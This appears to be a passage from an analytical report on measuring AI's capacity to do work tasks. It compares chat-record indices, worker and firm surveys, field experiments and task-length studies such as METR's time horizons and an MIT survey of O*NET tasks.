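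A slowdown is also poor evidence that a task is beyond AI. When Becker and colleagues let agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet work without a developer, the agents could often write the core of the required code but left out documentation or tests. These omissions showed that the tasks remained beyond that model. The 19% slowdown would have been the same if the agents' work had been complete and the developers had merely been slow to believe it.

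In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. Only 171 of the results come from experiments that also measured the AI by itself. In those, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. In decision tasks, the better one was usually the AI. An experiment without an AI-only group can therefore show a gain from teamwork but can't show whether the AI would have done better without the person. The collection excludes unpublished work, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work.

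The choice of tasks narrows the evidence further. GPT-4 had handled the consultants' shoe tasks well in earlier trials, and Alibaba's agent got only standard problems. Companies have little reason to pay for experiments on work where they expect AI to fail, yet that work is the most important to cover in a list of remaining tasks. The brand exercise is an exception, but the model it tested was three years old when the results appeared in a journal in 2026.

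Even so, tests can't replace these experiments, because a test score leaves out the time that people spend checking. In OpenAI's GDPval, an expert needs more than an hour to compare two pieces of work, but that time doesn't affect the AI's score. A company using the same AI would have to pay somebody to check the work, or accept the errors. Checking can take up workers' time even when the AI needs no correction. Alibaba's agent finished 3,874 chats with no takeover, but each chat still had a worker assigned to watch it.

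## Records and surveys of AI use at work

Field experiments cover a few occupations, mostly ones where somebody expected AI to help. Evidence about the rest of the economy comes from AI companies' records of conversations and from surveys of workers and firms. These sources often conflict, partly because AI companies count conversations, worker surveys count the people who use AI for a given task, and firm surveys count businesses that use AI for anything.

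### Matching conversations to tasks

People who ask a chatbot to shorten a letter seldom mention their occupation, so AI companies have to infer the task from the text. For its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic matches each conversation to a single O*NET task by working down a hierarchy of categories. Because each task belongs to an occupation, this also assigns the conversation to that occupation.

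In *Working with AI* (2025), Microsoft's Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues studied about 100,000 US conversations with Bing Copilot, a free chatbot, from the first nine months of 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to match each conversation to O*NET's 332 intermediate work activities. These activities apply across occupations, so the researchers did not have to guess each user's occupation. A request for help with a program counts as programming, whether it comes from a web developer or a data scientist. A conversation that matches several activities is divided equally among them.

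Tomlinson and colleagues also separate what the user wants to do from what the AI does. When someone asks how to print a document, the user's goal is to operate office equipment, while the AI's action is to train others to use equipment. The user still has to print the document, but the AI has explained something that a colleague might otherwise have had to explain. In 40% of conversations, the activities listed for the user's goal and for the AI's action did not overlap at all.

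The researchers then score each occupation by adding up its activities:

score = Σ (w × c × s)

Here w is the activity's weight in the occupation, c is the completion rate (the share of conversations in which the AI completed the user's task), and s is the scope (the share in which the AI could handle at least a moderate part of the activity). A question about what a mitochondrion is, for example, matches biological research, but answering it covers very little of that activity. An activity with a weight of 0.2, a completion rate of 80% and a scope of 50% adds 0.08 to the score. Activities that make up less than 0.05% of all use add nothing. The final score is the average of two calculations, one for users' goals and one for the AI's actions.

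The completion rate is meant to measure success as well as use. A smaller OpenAI model judged from each conversation whether the AI had completed the task, and activities that it rated highly also tended to get more thumbs-up clicks from users (a correlation above 0.75). But the model's ratings and users' immediate clicks are based only on the conversation, so they can't show whether, for example, a spreadsheet formula will still work next month. Anthropic similarly gets its success rates by asking Claude about each conversation.

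Tomlinson and colleagues warn against reading their scores as the share of work that AI affects, because that share depends heavily on the 0.05% cutoff. They chose the cutoff to minimize the number of occupations with all or none of their activities covered. That helps rank occupations, but a low score does not mean AI failed at the work.

### Anthropic's measure of observed use

The most widely used measure built on Claude records comes from Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*. Mouchel and colleagues give its formula for a single task:

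observed use = 1[W ≥ 100] × 1[β ≥ 0.5] × a

W is the number of work-related observations of the task in Claude traffic, and β is the task's score from the 2023 exposure ratings. Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The last term, a, ranges from 0.5 for tasks where people use Claude only as an aid to 1 for tasks where use is fully automated.

Because of the second condition, a task rated E0 in 2023 scores zero even if Claude's records contain thousands of fully automated uses of it. The measure therefore cannot reveal tasks that the raters wrongly called unexposed.

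Massenkoff and McCrory report that before this filter, tasks rated E1 accounted for 68% of Claude use and tasks rated E0 for 3%. The ratings therefore match the records on where most use occurs. But the filter removes the 3%, which someone compiling a list of remaining tasks would want to inspect, because there people are using AI for work that raters thought it could not speed up enough.

Only 7.6% of the tasks that Mouchel and colleagues matched to the measure score above zero. The minimum of 100 observations equals about 0.0025% of traffic, which implies some 4 million records. If people used Claude equally for all of O*NET's tasks, each task would have more than 200 records and meet the minimum. But use is concentrated in a few tasks. The Decoder reports that the ten most common made up 19% of traffic on Claude's website and apps in February 2026, down from 24% three months earlier. About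 30% of US workers, including cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics, are in occupations that score zero.

A count of chats also depends on how common the work is. The St. Louis Fed expresses this as

chats about a task = its share of all work × its adoption rate × chats needed per use

Suppose one task makes up 1% of all work, and a tenth of the people who do it use AI for it. Another makes up 0.01%, and everyone who does it uses AI for it. If both need the same number of chats for the same amount of work, the first task produces ten times as many chats as the second. The second could fall below the cutoff and score zero even though everyone who does it uses AI.

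Anthropic counts a conversation as automated if the user gives an instruction and takes the result, but also if the user keeps asking for changes, for example by asking Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. In the second case a person has corrected the AI's work, so the conversation doesn't show that AI can complete the task alone.

### The June 2026 index

In the latest edition of the index, from June 2026, Anthropic (2026) began to record what each conversation produced. Among work conversations in its chat and office products, 20% produced a document or report, 9% an explanation and 7% a draft email. Personal use made up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under half at weekends.

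How much people delegate depends on the product as well as the task. The median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds, while the median session that did so in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, took a single human prompt. About two-thirds of the overall difference in autonomy between the two products comes from people delegating more of the same kinds of work in Claude Code. A single prompt is better evidence of automation than 13 rounds, though the user may have rewritten the post afterwards in another program.

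Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 Claude users and linked their answers to their usage. It asked what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own, with five answers from "almost none" to "nearly all". This measures remaining tasks more directly than any count of chats. The answers were consistently higher than the observed-use measure for the same occupations and lower than the 2023 exposure scores. But respondents estimated a share without naming the tasks, and nobody checked their estimates. They were also unrepresentative of US workers, since about 30% worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers overall.

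Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Anthropic thinks managers may be using Claude for tasks other than management. If so, an index that assigns each conversation to an occupation will count much of managers' use under other occupations.

### What workers report

The St. Louis Fed's survey, by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin, David Deming and Tyler Schumacher, starts with each worker's known occupation, so the researchers don't have to infer it. Each worker sees the ten detailed work activities that rank as most important for their occupation in O*NET. They tick the ones they do, 4.7 on average, and then the ones that generative AI regularly helps them with. The researchers ran the survey online in four rounds and weighted the answers to match the US workforce.

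By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. The researchers describe this use as "widespread but shallow". More than 80% of occupations and about 40% of tasks had adoption rates above 20%. The highest rate for any task was 61.3%, for reading documents to gather technical information. Some occupations had higher rates, such as 81.2% for computer programmers, because occupation rates count everyone who uses AI for any part of the job.

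Ten tasks at the bottom of the table have an adoption rate of zero. They include driving trucks and collecting specimens from patients, but also recording service or repair activities, which is mostly writing. A zero can come from as few as 20 answers, and a sample of 20 workers would contain no users about 5% of the time even if the true adoption rate were 14%.

The choice to use AI depends more on the worker than on the task. The task explains 11% of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it. The task and the worker together explain 44%, and age, sex, race and education account for little of the increase. Experience with AI may be one reason workers differ. Among current users, those who had been using it six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users, after adjusting for occupation and other differences. A worker's chance of using AI for a given task also rises by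 an estimated 5.4 to 7.0 percentage points when their use of it for other tasks rises by ten points.

Rising use is an imperfect measure of progress in AI. If workers who learn to use AI for one task then try it on others, adoption will keep growing for a while even if the technology stops improving.

The survey is also a test of exposure scores. Five of the six scores that the researchers compared explain between 5% and 53% of the variation in adoption across occupations. The sixth, the 2018 machine learning index of Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock, explains less than 1%. The three scores from *GPTs are GPTs* can also be compared with adoption across tasks:

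| 2023 score | What counts as exposed | Variation explained across occupations | Variation explained across tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | Tasks a chatbot alone speeds up enough | 5% | 7% |
| β | The same, plus half credit for tasks that need extra software | 40% | 34% |
| ζ | The same, with full credit for tasks that need extra software | 50% | 44% |

ζ, the score that gives the most credit to software that had not yet been built, predicts adoption best, probably because much of that software now exists. It still explains at most half of the variation in adoption.

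The survey can also miss AI use, because people may not notice AI built into other software and because the survey covers only each occupation's top ten tasks. "Regularly helps" can mean anything from correcting the spelling in a report to writing all of it.

### Why surveys and chat records disagree

The researchers compared their survey with chat records from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. For each source they calculated what share of all AI use went to each of the 332 intermediate activities:

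| Sources compared | Correlation of shares | Correlation of rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Worker survey and OpenAI | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Worker survey and Anthropic | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Worker survey and Microsoft | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| OpenAI and Microsoft | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| Anthropic and Microsoft | 0.08 | 0.62 |

All the correlations between shares are below 0.4. The rankings agree much better, so the sources differ more in how much of the use goes to a few very large activities than in which activities people use AI for. A single activity accounts for half or more of the squared differences between the survey and each company's records.

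For OpenAI, that activity is "Edit written materials or documents", which accounts for more than 15% of the company's chats, yet only 2.4% of workers are in occupations whose O*NET record includes it. Far more people than that edit text at work, but O*NET usually treats editing as part of a larger task, such as preparing a report or drafting a legal document. When a chat contains only a paragraph and a request to tighten it, the classifier has no information about the larger task, so it assigns the general label. Similarly, 16.7% of Anthropic's conversations fall under designing computer systems or applications, and 23.2% of Microsoft's under gathering information. The largest activity in the survey, directing an organisation's operations, accounts for only 4.1% of the use.

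A lawyer who asks AI to tidy a contract will appear in OpenAI's records as someone editing, and in the survey as someone using AI to draft legal documents. Both descriptions are accurate, but the chat record is closer to what the AI did, while the survey answer gives the purpose of the work. This becomes a problem when researchers convert chats into scores for occupations, because the lawyer's request then raises the score for editors. Bick and colleagues think occupational scores built this way are likely to be inaccurate, and include Massenkoff and McCrory's among them.

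Misclassification probably does not fully explain the differences between the datasets. When the researchers grouped the activities into nine broad categories, the correlation between OpenAI's and Anthropic's shares rose to 0.94, but the survey's correlations with them reached only 0.58 and 0.56, and Microsoft's data still did not correlate well with any of the others. The companies have different customers, and the OpenAI and Anthropic datasets in this comparison leave out employer accounts, through which many people use AI at work.

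### What firms report

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. In the survey covering September 21 to October 4, 2026, 24.6% had done so, up from 17.3% in early November 2025, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. That is slightly more than businesses had predicted. Between December and May, 20% to 23% expected to be using AI within six months, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

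Older figures are not comparable because until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". Goldschlag, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group, points out that one business that "uses" AI may need it to make what it sells, while another only automates its customer service. The share of businesses using AI in late 2025 was about 10% under the narrower question. It rose to about 18% under the broader wording, as Tabarrok (2026) notes in *AI and Employment*. If the two series were joined, AI use would appear to nearly double within weeks because the question changed.

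The share of firms using AI also depends on whether each firm counts equally. A chart of Census Bureau figures in Willison (2026), *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, shows that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49, averaged over six surveys. Weighting firms by employment therefore gives a higher figure. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when firms were weighted by employment.

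Other surveys report much higher numbers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the 18% of firms with the roughly 41% of workers who said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work. Differences in firm size explain part of the gap, and some workers may use AI without the knowledge of the person answering the survey for their company. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69% of their firms used AI. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product by September 2026. Paying for AI is not the same as using it, since a firm can pay for a product that nobody opened in the past two weeks or use a free one.

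These percentages don't show which tasks AI is used for or how heavily it is used. A plumbing company whose owner drafts one advertisement with a chatbot counts as an AI user, and so does an insurer whose software settles claims. More than two-thirds of the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI regularly, but their use averaged only 1.5 hours a week.

Firm surveys are more useful as evidence on replacement. In the winter of 2025–26, the Census Bureau asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment over six months, and 95.7% reported no change, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease. But a business can keep all its staff while AI takes over some of their tasks, or it can hire fewer people later. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found few layoffs but reduced hiring. It also found that the most valuable uses often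 involved reorganising roles around AI, which may leave no single task that can be identified as replaced.

### Reasons for not using AI

Bick and colleagues describe the choice to use AI with a simple condition. Worker i uses AI for task t if

gₜ > μₜ + ξᵢ + εᵢₜ

where gₜ is the productivity gain from using AI for the task. The terms on the right are barriers. Some apply to the task whoever does it (μₜ), such as a ban on entering confidential data. Others apply to the worker on every task (ξᵢ), such as never having learned to use AI, and the rest are particular to that worker and that task (εᵢₜ). Only the gain depends directly on how well AI does the work, so a task can have no users even if AI does it perfectly.

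In practice, at least six different situations can leave a task with no recorded use:

| Reason | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| AI fails at the task | It misreads handwritten invoices | Test it on real cases |
| No access | A bank gives its tellers no AI tool | Ask what the employer provides |
| Rules | Patient records must stay inside one system | Read the policy or the law |
| Cost | Checking takes as long as doing the work | Time both |
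| Habit | The worker has never tried it | Compare people who do the same task |
| Use on another platform | A lawyer uses a specialised legal service | Ask workers instead of one AI company |

Massenkoff and McCrory give an example that could fit several rows. The 2023 ratings put authorising drug refills and sending prescription information to pharmacies in E1, but they had not seen Claude do this task. They accept that AI could speed it up, and suggest that legal limits, special software or human checks can keep such tasks out of the records. Liability for a wrong prescription may be another barrier.

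When Mouchel and colleagues calibrated their index to Claude use, they used their seven AI models' ratings to help decide which zeros in the usage data meant that AI could not do the task. This is better than treating every zero as a failure of AI, but it fills the gaps in the usage data with more AI opinions about task descriptions.

### Use without success

Use is also weak evidence that AI succeeds at a task. A worker who asks AI for a report, dislikes it and writes another by hand leaves the same kind of record as one who sends the AI's version to a client. The programmers in METR's first experiment kept using AI even though it slowed them down.

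Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026) argue in *Who Delegates to AI?* that a conversation with a chatbot requires too little commitment to show that someone relies on AI. They instead study "skill files", written instructions that tell an AI agent how to do a recurring piece of work. They took about 888,000 work-related skill files from public collections on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and measured how closely the files' descriptions resembled O*NET's task statements. The resulting index of occupations was more similar to measures of what AI can do than to measures of chatbot use. The researchers attribute this to people building agents only where they expect them to work reliably.

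Writing instructions for an agent takes more commitment than asking a question, but the file only shows what its author wanted the agent to do. Many files may describe agents that never worked well, and most people who publish them are technically skilled early adopters. The method also matches files to tasks by similar wording, so a file for scheduling deliveries could match a dispatcher's task without covering the telephone calls that take up the dispatcher's day.

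### Clerical work

Clerical jobs are a good test of these measures because the exposure scores are high and adoption is much lower. By Massenkoff and McCrory's calculation, office and administrative occupations have an average β of 90%. Bick and colleagues predicted each occupation's adoption rate from its ζ score and compared it with what workers reported:

| Occupation | Predicted adoption | Reported adoption |
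|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54.0% | 7.6% |
| Tellers | 51.8% | 18.1% |
| Data entry keyers | 56.1% | 26.7% |
| Customer service representatives | 61.0% | 30.1% |
| Insurance claims and policy processing clerks | 61.0% | 34.4% |

The researchers suggest that these workers may have limited technical skills, little incentive to try AI, fixed procedures to follow or confidential data to protect. The survey did not ask about any of these barriers, so they remain plausible guesses. Limited skills can't explain every case of overestimated adoption, because operations research analysts, who use mathematics and computers all day, also report 33.0% adoption against a predicted 61.0%.

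According to Kent Applied's figures, 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses use AI, above the national 24.6%, so medical secretaries' low adoption does not seem to come from the health sector as a whole avoiding AI. A clinic may still give AI to its doctors and not to its secretaries. Rules about patient data remain a likely barrier, and preparing health or medical documents has an adoption rate of just 14.6%.

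The exposure scores may also be too high, which would explain some of the gap. Checking documents for accuracy or compliance has a predicted adoption rate of 27.6% but an observed rate of 7.9%. If AI occasionally misses an error and a clerk has to reread every form, using it saves no time, which a rater could easily overlook when imagining AI reading a form faster than a clerk. Low use would then reflect a real limit of AI, though it could also result from a ban or a lack of training, and the survey provides no way to tell these causes apart.

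The measures can differ widely for a single occupation, as they do for data entry keyers. Only 26.7% of data entry keyers say they use generative AI, yet Massenkoff and McCrory give the occupation a coverage of 67%, among the highest of all. The difference makes sense because a company can connect its software directly to Claude and have it read invoices and fill in a database, with no data entry keyer involved. This use raises the occupation's coverage, while the survey reaches only people who still hold the job, including those who type in whatever the software can't handle.

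An adoption rate can stay low, or even fall, while AI replaces people, because workers who lose the task drop out of the calculation. A task counts toward the 67% if it has at least 100 work-related observations, whatever share of the work they represent, so the figure doesn't mean that Claude does two-thirds of the country's data entry. Neither figure gives the share of invoices that AI enters correctly without anyone checking, which an employer would need to know before leaving the work to it.

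## Long tasks

The length of a task is the working time a skilled person needs to finish it. Typing in an invoice takes a minute or two, while preparing a company's accounts for an audit can take weeks. O*NET does not record this time, and readers can seldom infer it from the wording of a task statement. For example, "Assist students who need extra help with their coursework outside of class" covers both a five-minute question after a lecture and weekly tutoring for a term.

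A task's length is the time spent working on it, which can be much shorter than the elapsed time. An architect may fill in a planning application in two hours and then wait ten weeks for the decision. Length also doesn't show how many steps depend on one another. Checking 500 expense receipts takes a day, but a mistake on one receipt doesn't affect the next. Long tasks can also be easy, as this one is, while a radiologist may spend two minutes on an ambiguous scan and get it wrong.

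The difficulty of a task for AI rises unevenly with its length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily. Progressing from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

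### Whether errors multiply

The usual argument that long tasks are hard for AI is arithmetical. If a task has n steps, each has to be right, and the AI gets each one right with probability p, then

chance of success = pⁿ

With p = 99%, the chance of success is 37% for a 100-step task and 13% for a 200-step task. Raising p to 99.9% increases the chance for the 100-step task to 90%, so on this argument a small gain in reliability makes much longer tasks possible.

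The formula assumes that no mistake can be repaired. Suppose the AI still errs on 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine mistakes out of ten. Then only 0.1% of steps leave an unfixed mistake, and the chance of finishing 100 steps is again 90%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that recent gains on long tasks seemed to come mainly from greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. This kind of recovery is easier in software because a faulty program often crashes, which reveals the mistake. An agent that misreads a client's wishes may not find out until the client sees the result.

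The formula also assumes that errors are independent. In practice they probably cluster, which can make the formula too pessimistic. A system that makes no errors on half of its tasks and gets 98% of steps right on the other half still averages 99% per step, but it completes 57% of 100-step tasks instead of 37%. One misunderstanding can also spoil 30 steps in a row, which lowers the average a lot but ruins only one task. But an agent that loses track of decisions it made hours earlier will make more errors as the work goes on, and then the formula is too optimistic.

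If errors occur at a constant rate per hour of work, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. A system that completes half of its one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and only 0.1% of ten-hour tasks. Researchers can test this simple version of the argument by comparing success rates across task lengths.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of how success changes with length is METR's time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it, a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, at which the model has an even chance of success. METR first times experts on a set of tasks, then has each AI model attempt every task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. It fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

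chance of success = 1 / (1 + (T / h)^β)

where T is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR estimates h and β separately for each model.

The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate p, which METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) calculates as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). If h is 40 hours and β is 1, the 80% horizon is 10 hours and the 99% horizon is 24 minutes. Higher success rates matter more for a list of remaining tasks, because a model with a 50% horizon of a week fails at half of all week-long tasks.

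The estimates have risen quickly. Kwa and colleagues put OpenAI's o3, one of the best models of early 2025, at about 110 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but the best models had apparently passed that by November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks about a working week long, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

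None of these figures is precise. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do nearly all of METR's tasks, few of which were very long. METR had also guessed the human times for many of the longest tasks instead of measuring them. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a systematic error in human times as large as the usual difference between people moves every horizon by a factor of 2.3, which would turn 40 hours into 17 or 92. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR's averages omit, raises horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time is much more certain, and changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

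The horizons also describe a narrow range of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that the original tasks all involved software engineering or research, and ran from one second to 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measure in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of these, AI models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of the designs useful.

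### A survey covering 6,648 O*NET tasks

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT fitted the same kind of curve to a far wider range of work and found that task length made little difference. They started with the 18,786 tasks in O*NET and used GPT-4 to pick out the 11,768 (63%) on which a language model could save at least 10% of the time. They then used GPT-5 to write realistic cases of each task, about 150 words long, and to check that a model could answer each one in text without further information.

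The published results cover 6,648 of these tasks, about 35% of O*NET's list. Each case went to five of 41 models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, with a limit of 700 words per answer. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9 without being told that AI had written them. They also estimated how long each case would take a person. The median estimate was 2.75 hours, and the longest estimates were more than a week.

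A score of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the answer without edits. Of the 60,845 ratings, 60% reached that level. Half (49.7%) reached the quality of an average worker, and 27% were better than that. In one five-minute case, a restaurant's till has broken down and the waiter has to split a bill among five guests, with half-price appetisers and separate taxes on food and alcohol. One model's answer failed because it charged each of two groups the discounted price of a whole plate of calamari for half a plate.

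For answers usable without edits, the fitted curve is

log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(T)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. T has to be in minutes, because in hours the curve would give 71% at the median length, well above the 60% average. The curves for all three quality levels imply these success rates:

| Length of task | Usable without edits | At least average quality | Better than average |
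|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 70% | 60% | 34% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 53% | 29% |
| 10 hours | 57% | 46% | 25% |
| 40 hours | 53% | 42% | 23% |

Increasing task length from one hour to ten lowers the success rate by only six or seven percentage points. If errors occurred at a constant rate per hour, a system that completed 63% of one-hour tasks would complete 1% of ten-hour tasks.

Success varied more by occupation than by task length. It was lowest in legal work, at 49.8%, and highest in installation, maintenance and repair, at 69%. Installation, maintenance and repair ranks highest because the survey includes only the parts of that work that a text answer can handle. Task length mattered most in personal care, engineering and computing, and had no statistically clear effect in about half of the 22 job families, including law and health care.

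Newer models did better at every length. On 90-minute tasks, the success rate of the best models rose from about 60% in spring 2024 to more than 70% in summer 2025. Mertens and colleagues project that the rate will be 88% to 97% for most tasks of this kind by 2030. They treat that as an upper bound because it depends on progress continuing at the same pace.

They also calculate that the length of task AI can do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, but they warn against relying on this number. Doubling a task's length lowers the success rate by only about two percentage points, so a gain of just two points doubles the feasible length. Because success changes so little with task length, high reliability is also hard to reach. At an 80% success rate, the feasible length never exceeded about five minutes during the study.

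### Why one curve is steep and the other flat

In the MIT data from Mertens and colleagues, the slope of success against task length is −0.27. On the same scale, the slope in METR's data is −1.08, four times as steep. If the success rate starts at 60%, a tenfold increase in task length would lower it to 53% on the MIT slope and 34% on METR's.

The MIT team rules out some simple explanations. METR's suite includes tasks of a few seconds, which almost every model gets right, but removing the shortest ones only changes the slope to −0.99. Workers' guesses about length are rough, and rough measurements flatten a curve, but the typical guess would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. Combining the models does not explain it either, because the slopes for individual models are mostly as flat as the combined one. Mertens and colleagues think the most likely cause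 is the type of task. METR's tasks, such as finding a subtle bug, tend to have one right outcome, while much office work has many acceptable ones.

That is plausible, but the form of the answers probably matters at least as much. The survey's week-long example comes from the O*NET task of devising programmes to develop executive potential among lower-level employees. A manufacturer with 1,200 staff wants a nine-month course for future supervisors, and the prompt asks the model to describe its design and how it would evaluate the results. The 30-minute example asks only for an outline of a tutoring session. A person might need a week for the first task, but the model writes a few hundred words in both cases, so errors have little more chance to build up in the first than in the second.

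Mertens and colleagues point out that the word limit could have hurt results on long tasks most, making the curve steeper. That would have happened if raters had expected a week's worth of material, but their ratings suggest that many of them judged the answer as a good outline instead.

Grading may also flatten the curve. A computer can check the results of most METR tasks, so a single bug can cause hours of otherwise good work to fail. The MIT raters read an answer and imagined a manager's reaction. Reading is enough to catch a wrong restaurant bill, but a flaw in a nine-month training plan might appear only when a night shift has nobody left to cover for the trainees. Longer tasks leave more room for flaws that a reader might miss.

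The selection of tasks affects the level of success more than the slope. GPT-4 had removed tasks it rated as having little use for a language model, and GPT-5 had supplied all the necessary facts. On the job, workers can spend much of a long task collecting such facts. The 60% therefore applies to self-contained written work, not to all of O*NET or even all office work.

But these differences don't explain every flat curve. Agents on the Remote Labor Index had to deliver finished freelance projects, and they did not succeed less often on longer ones either. Length may really matter less in design than in software, where one part of a program often depends on many others.

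### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's records of its own researchers provide a further comparison, because the tasks are real and the agents have to do the whole job. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, the company estimated how often its coding agents completed the tasks that researchers gave them without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results by the time a person would need:

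| Length for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Tasks in the second band are about twice as long as those in the first. Doubling the length would lower October's 46% success rate to 44% on MIT's slope, 38% on METR's, and 21% if errors multiplied at a constant rate. The actual rate was 35%, closest to METR's curve. Long research tasks thus seem clearly harder for agents than short ones, but by much less than a constant error rate would predict.

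Two bands are weak evidence, and they may contain different kinds of work. Nobody timed a person on these tasks. An earlier OpenAI report from September, also called *Research acceleration*, made such estimates using an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded, and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. Researchers also choose what to delegate, and presumably keep back long tasks they expect an agent to fail.

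According to the September report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours over the previous six months had needed at least one intervention. The word "unaided" matters because a count of all successes would have included many tasks in which a person had to correct the agent.

The kind of work predicted agents' success better than the length of the task. According to EconoTimes, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports the same gap.

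In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that OpenAI's data undermine forecasts based on METR's horizons. Naam estimates that the best models would have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's tasks in September, 133 times the roughly 12-minute figure for work inside OpenAI.

The size of the gap is uncertain. Naam derived the 26.7 hours by converting an index of other benchmark scores into a horizon, not from METR's measurements. Naam also discusses the objection that some delegated tasks may be impossible as the researcher specified them. If 15% of tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, so its 80% horizon would look very short even if it were highly capable. Still, a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours is hard to reconcile with a 50% horizon of a working week, unless the tasks in METR's suite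 are much tidier than a researcher's. Naam argues that they are, because a benchmark needs tasks whose results a machine can mark as right or wrong.

### Projects that run for months

Length alone does not put a month-long task beyond AI's reach. A review on the blog emptysqua.re of Kwa and colleagues' paper argues that the most important question about such a task is whether the AI can test its result. With a reliable test, an agent can detect a failed attempt and try again, so it can recover from most errors. For example, rewriting a large program so that it behaves exactly like the old one takes a long time, but the agent can check its work by comparing the two programs' behavior.

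Running a project for months while its goals change is a better candidate for work that remains beyond AI. In the MIT survey, models had to design the manufacturer's nine-month course. Someone running that course may learn in the third month that two mentors have resigned, and in the fifth that the chief operating officer wants half the budget back. A union may object to how the company chose the participants. The original request then no longer defines a good result, and the person running the course has to notice this and propose a new plan.

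OpenAI's reports suggest that agents do little of this kind of work, even where they do a lot of other work. The company says it now has an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and high-level planning accounted for only a minimal share of the text OpenAI's agents produced. This evidence is about how agents are used, so it does not prove that they would plan badly. However, METR's researchers tried AI on a similar task, asking it for new test designs, and rejected every one.

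A proper test would give an AI system the course, the budget and a mailbox for nine months, then compare the results with those of courses that people ran. The testers would have to decide in advance what counts as human correction. Telling the AI that the chief operating officer has cut the budget would only give it information that a human manager would also receive. But if a colleague has to point out that the AI is still spending the old budget, that is a correction, and the task remains beyond AI.

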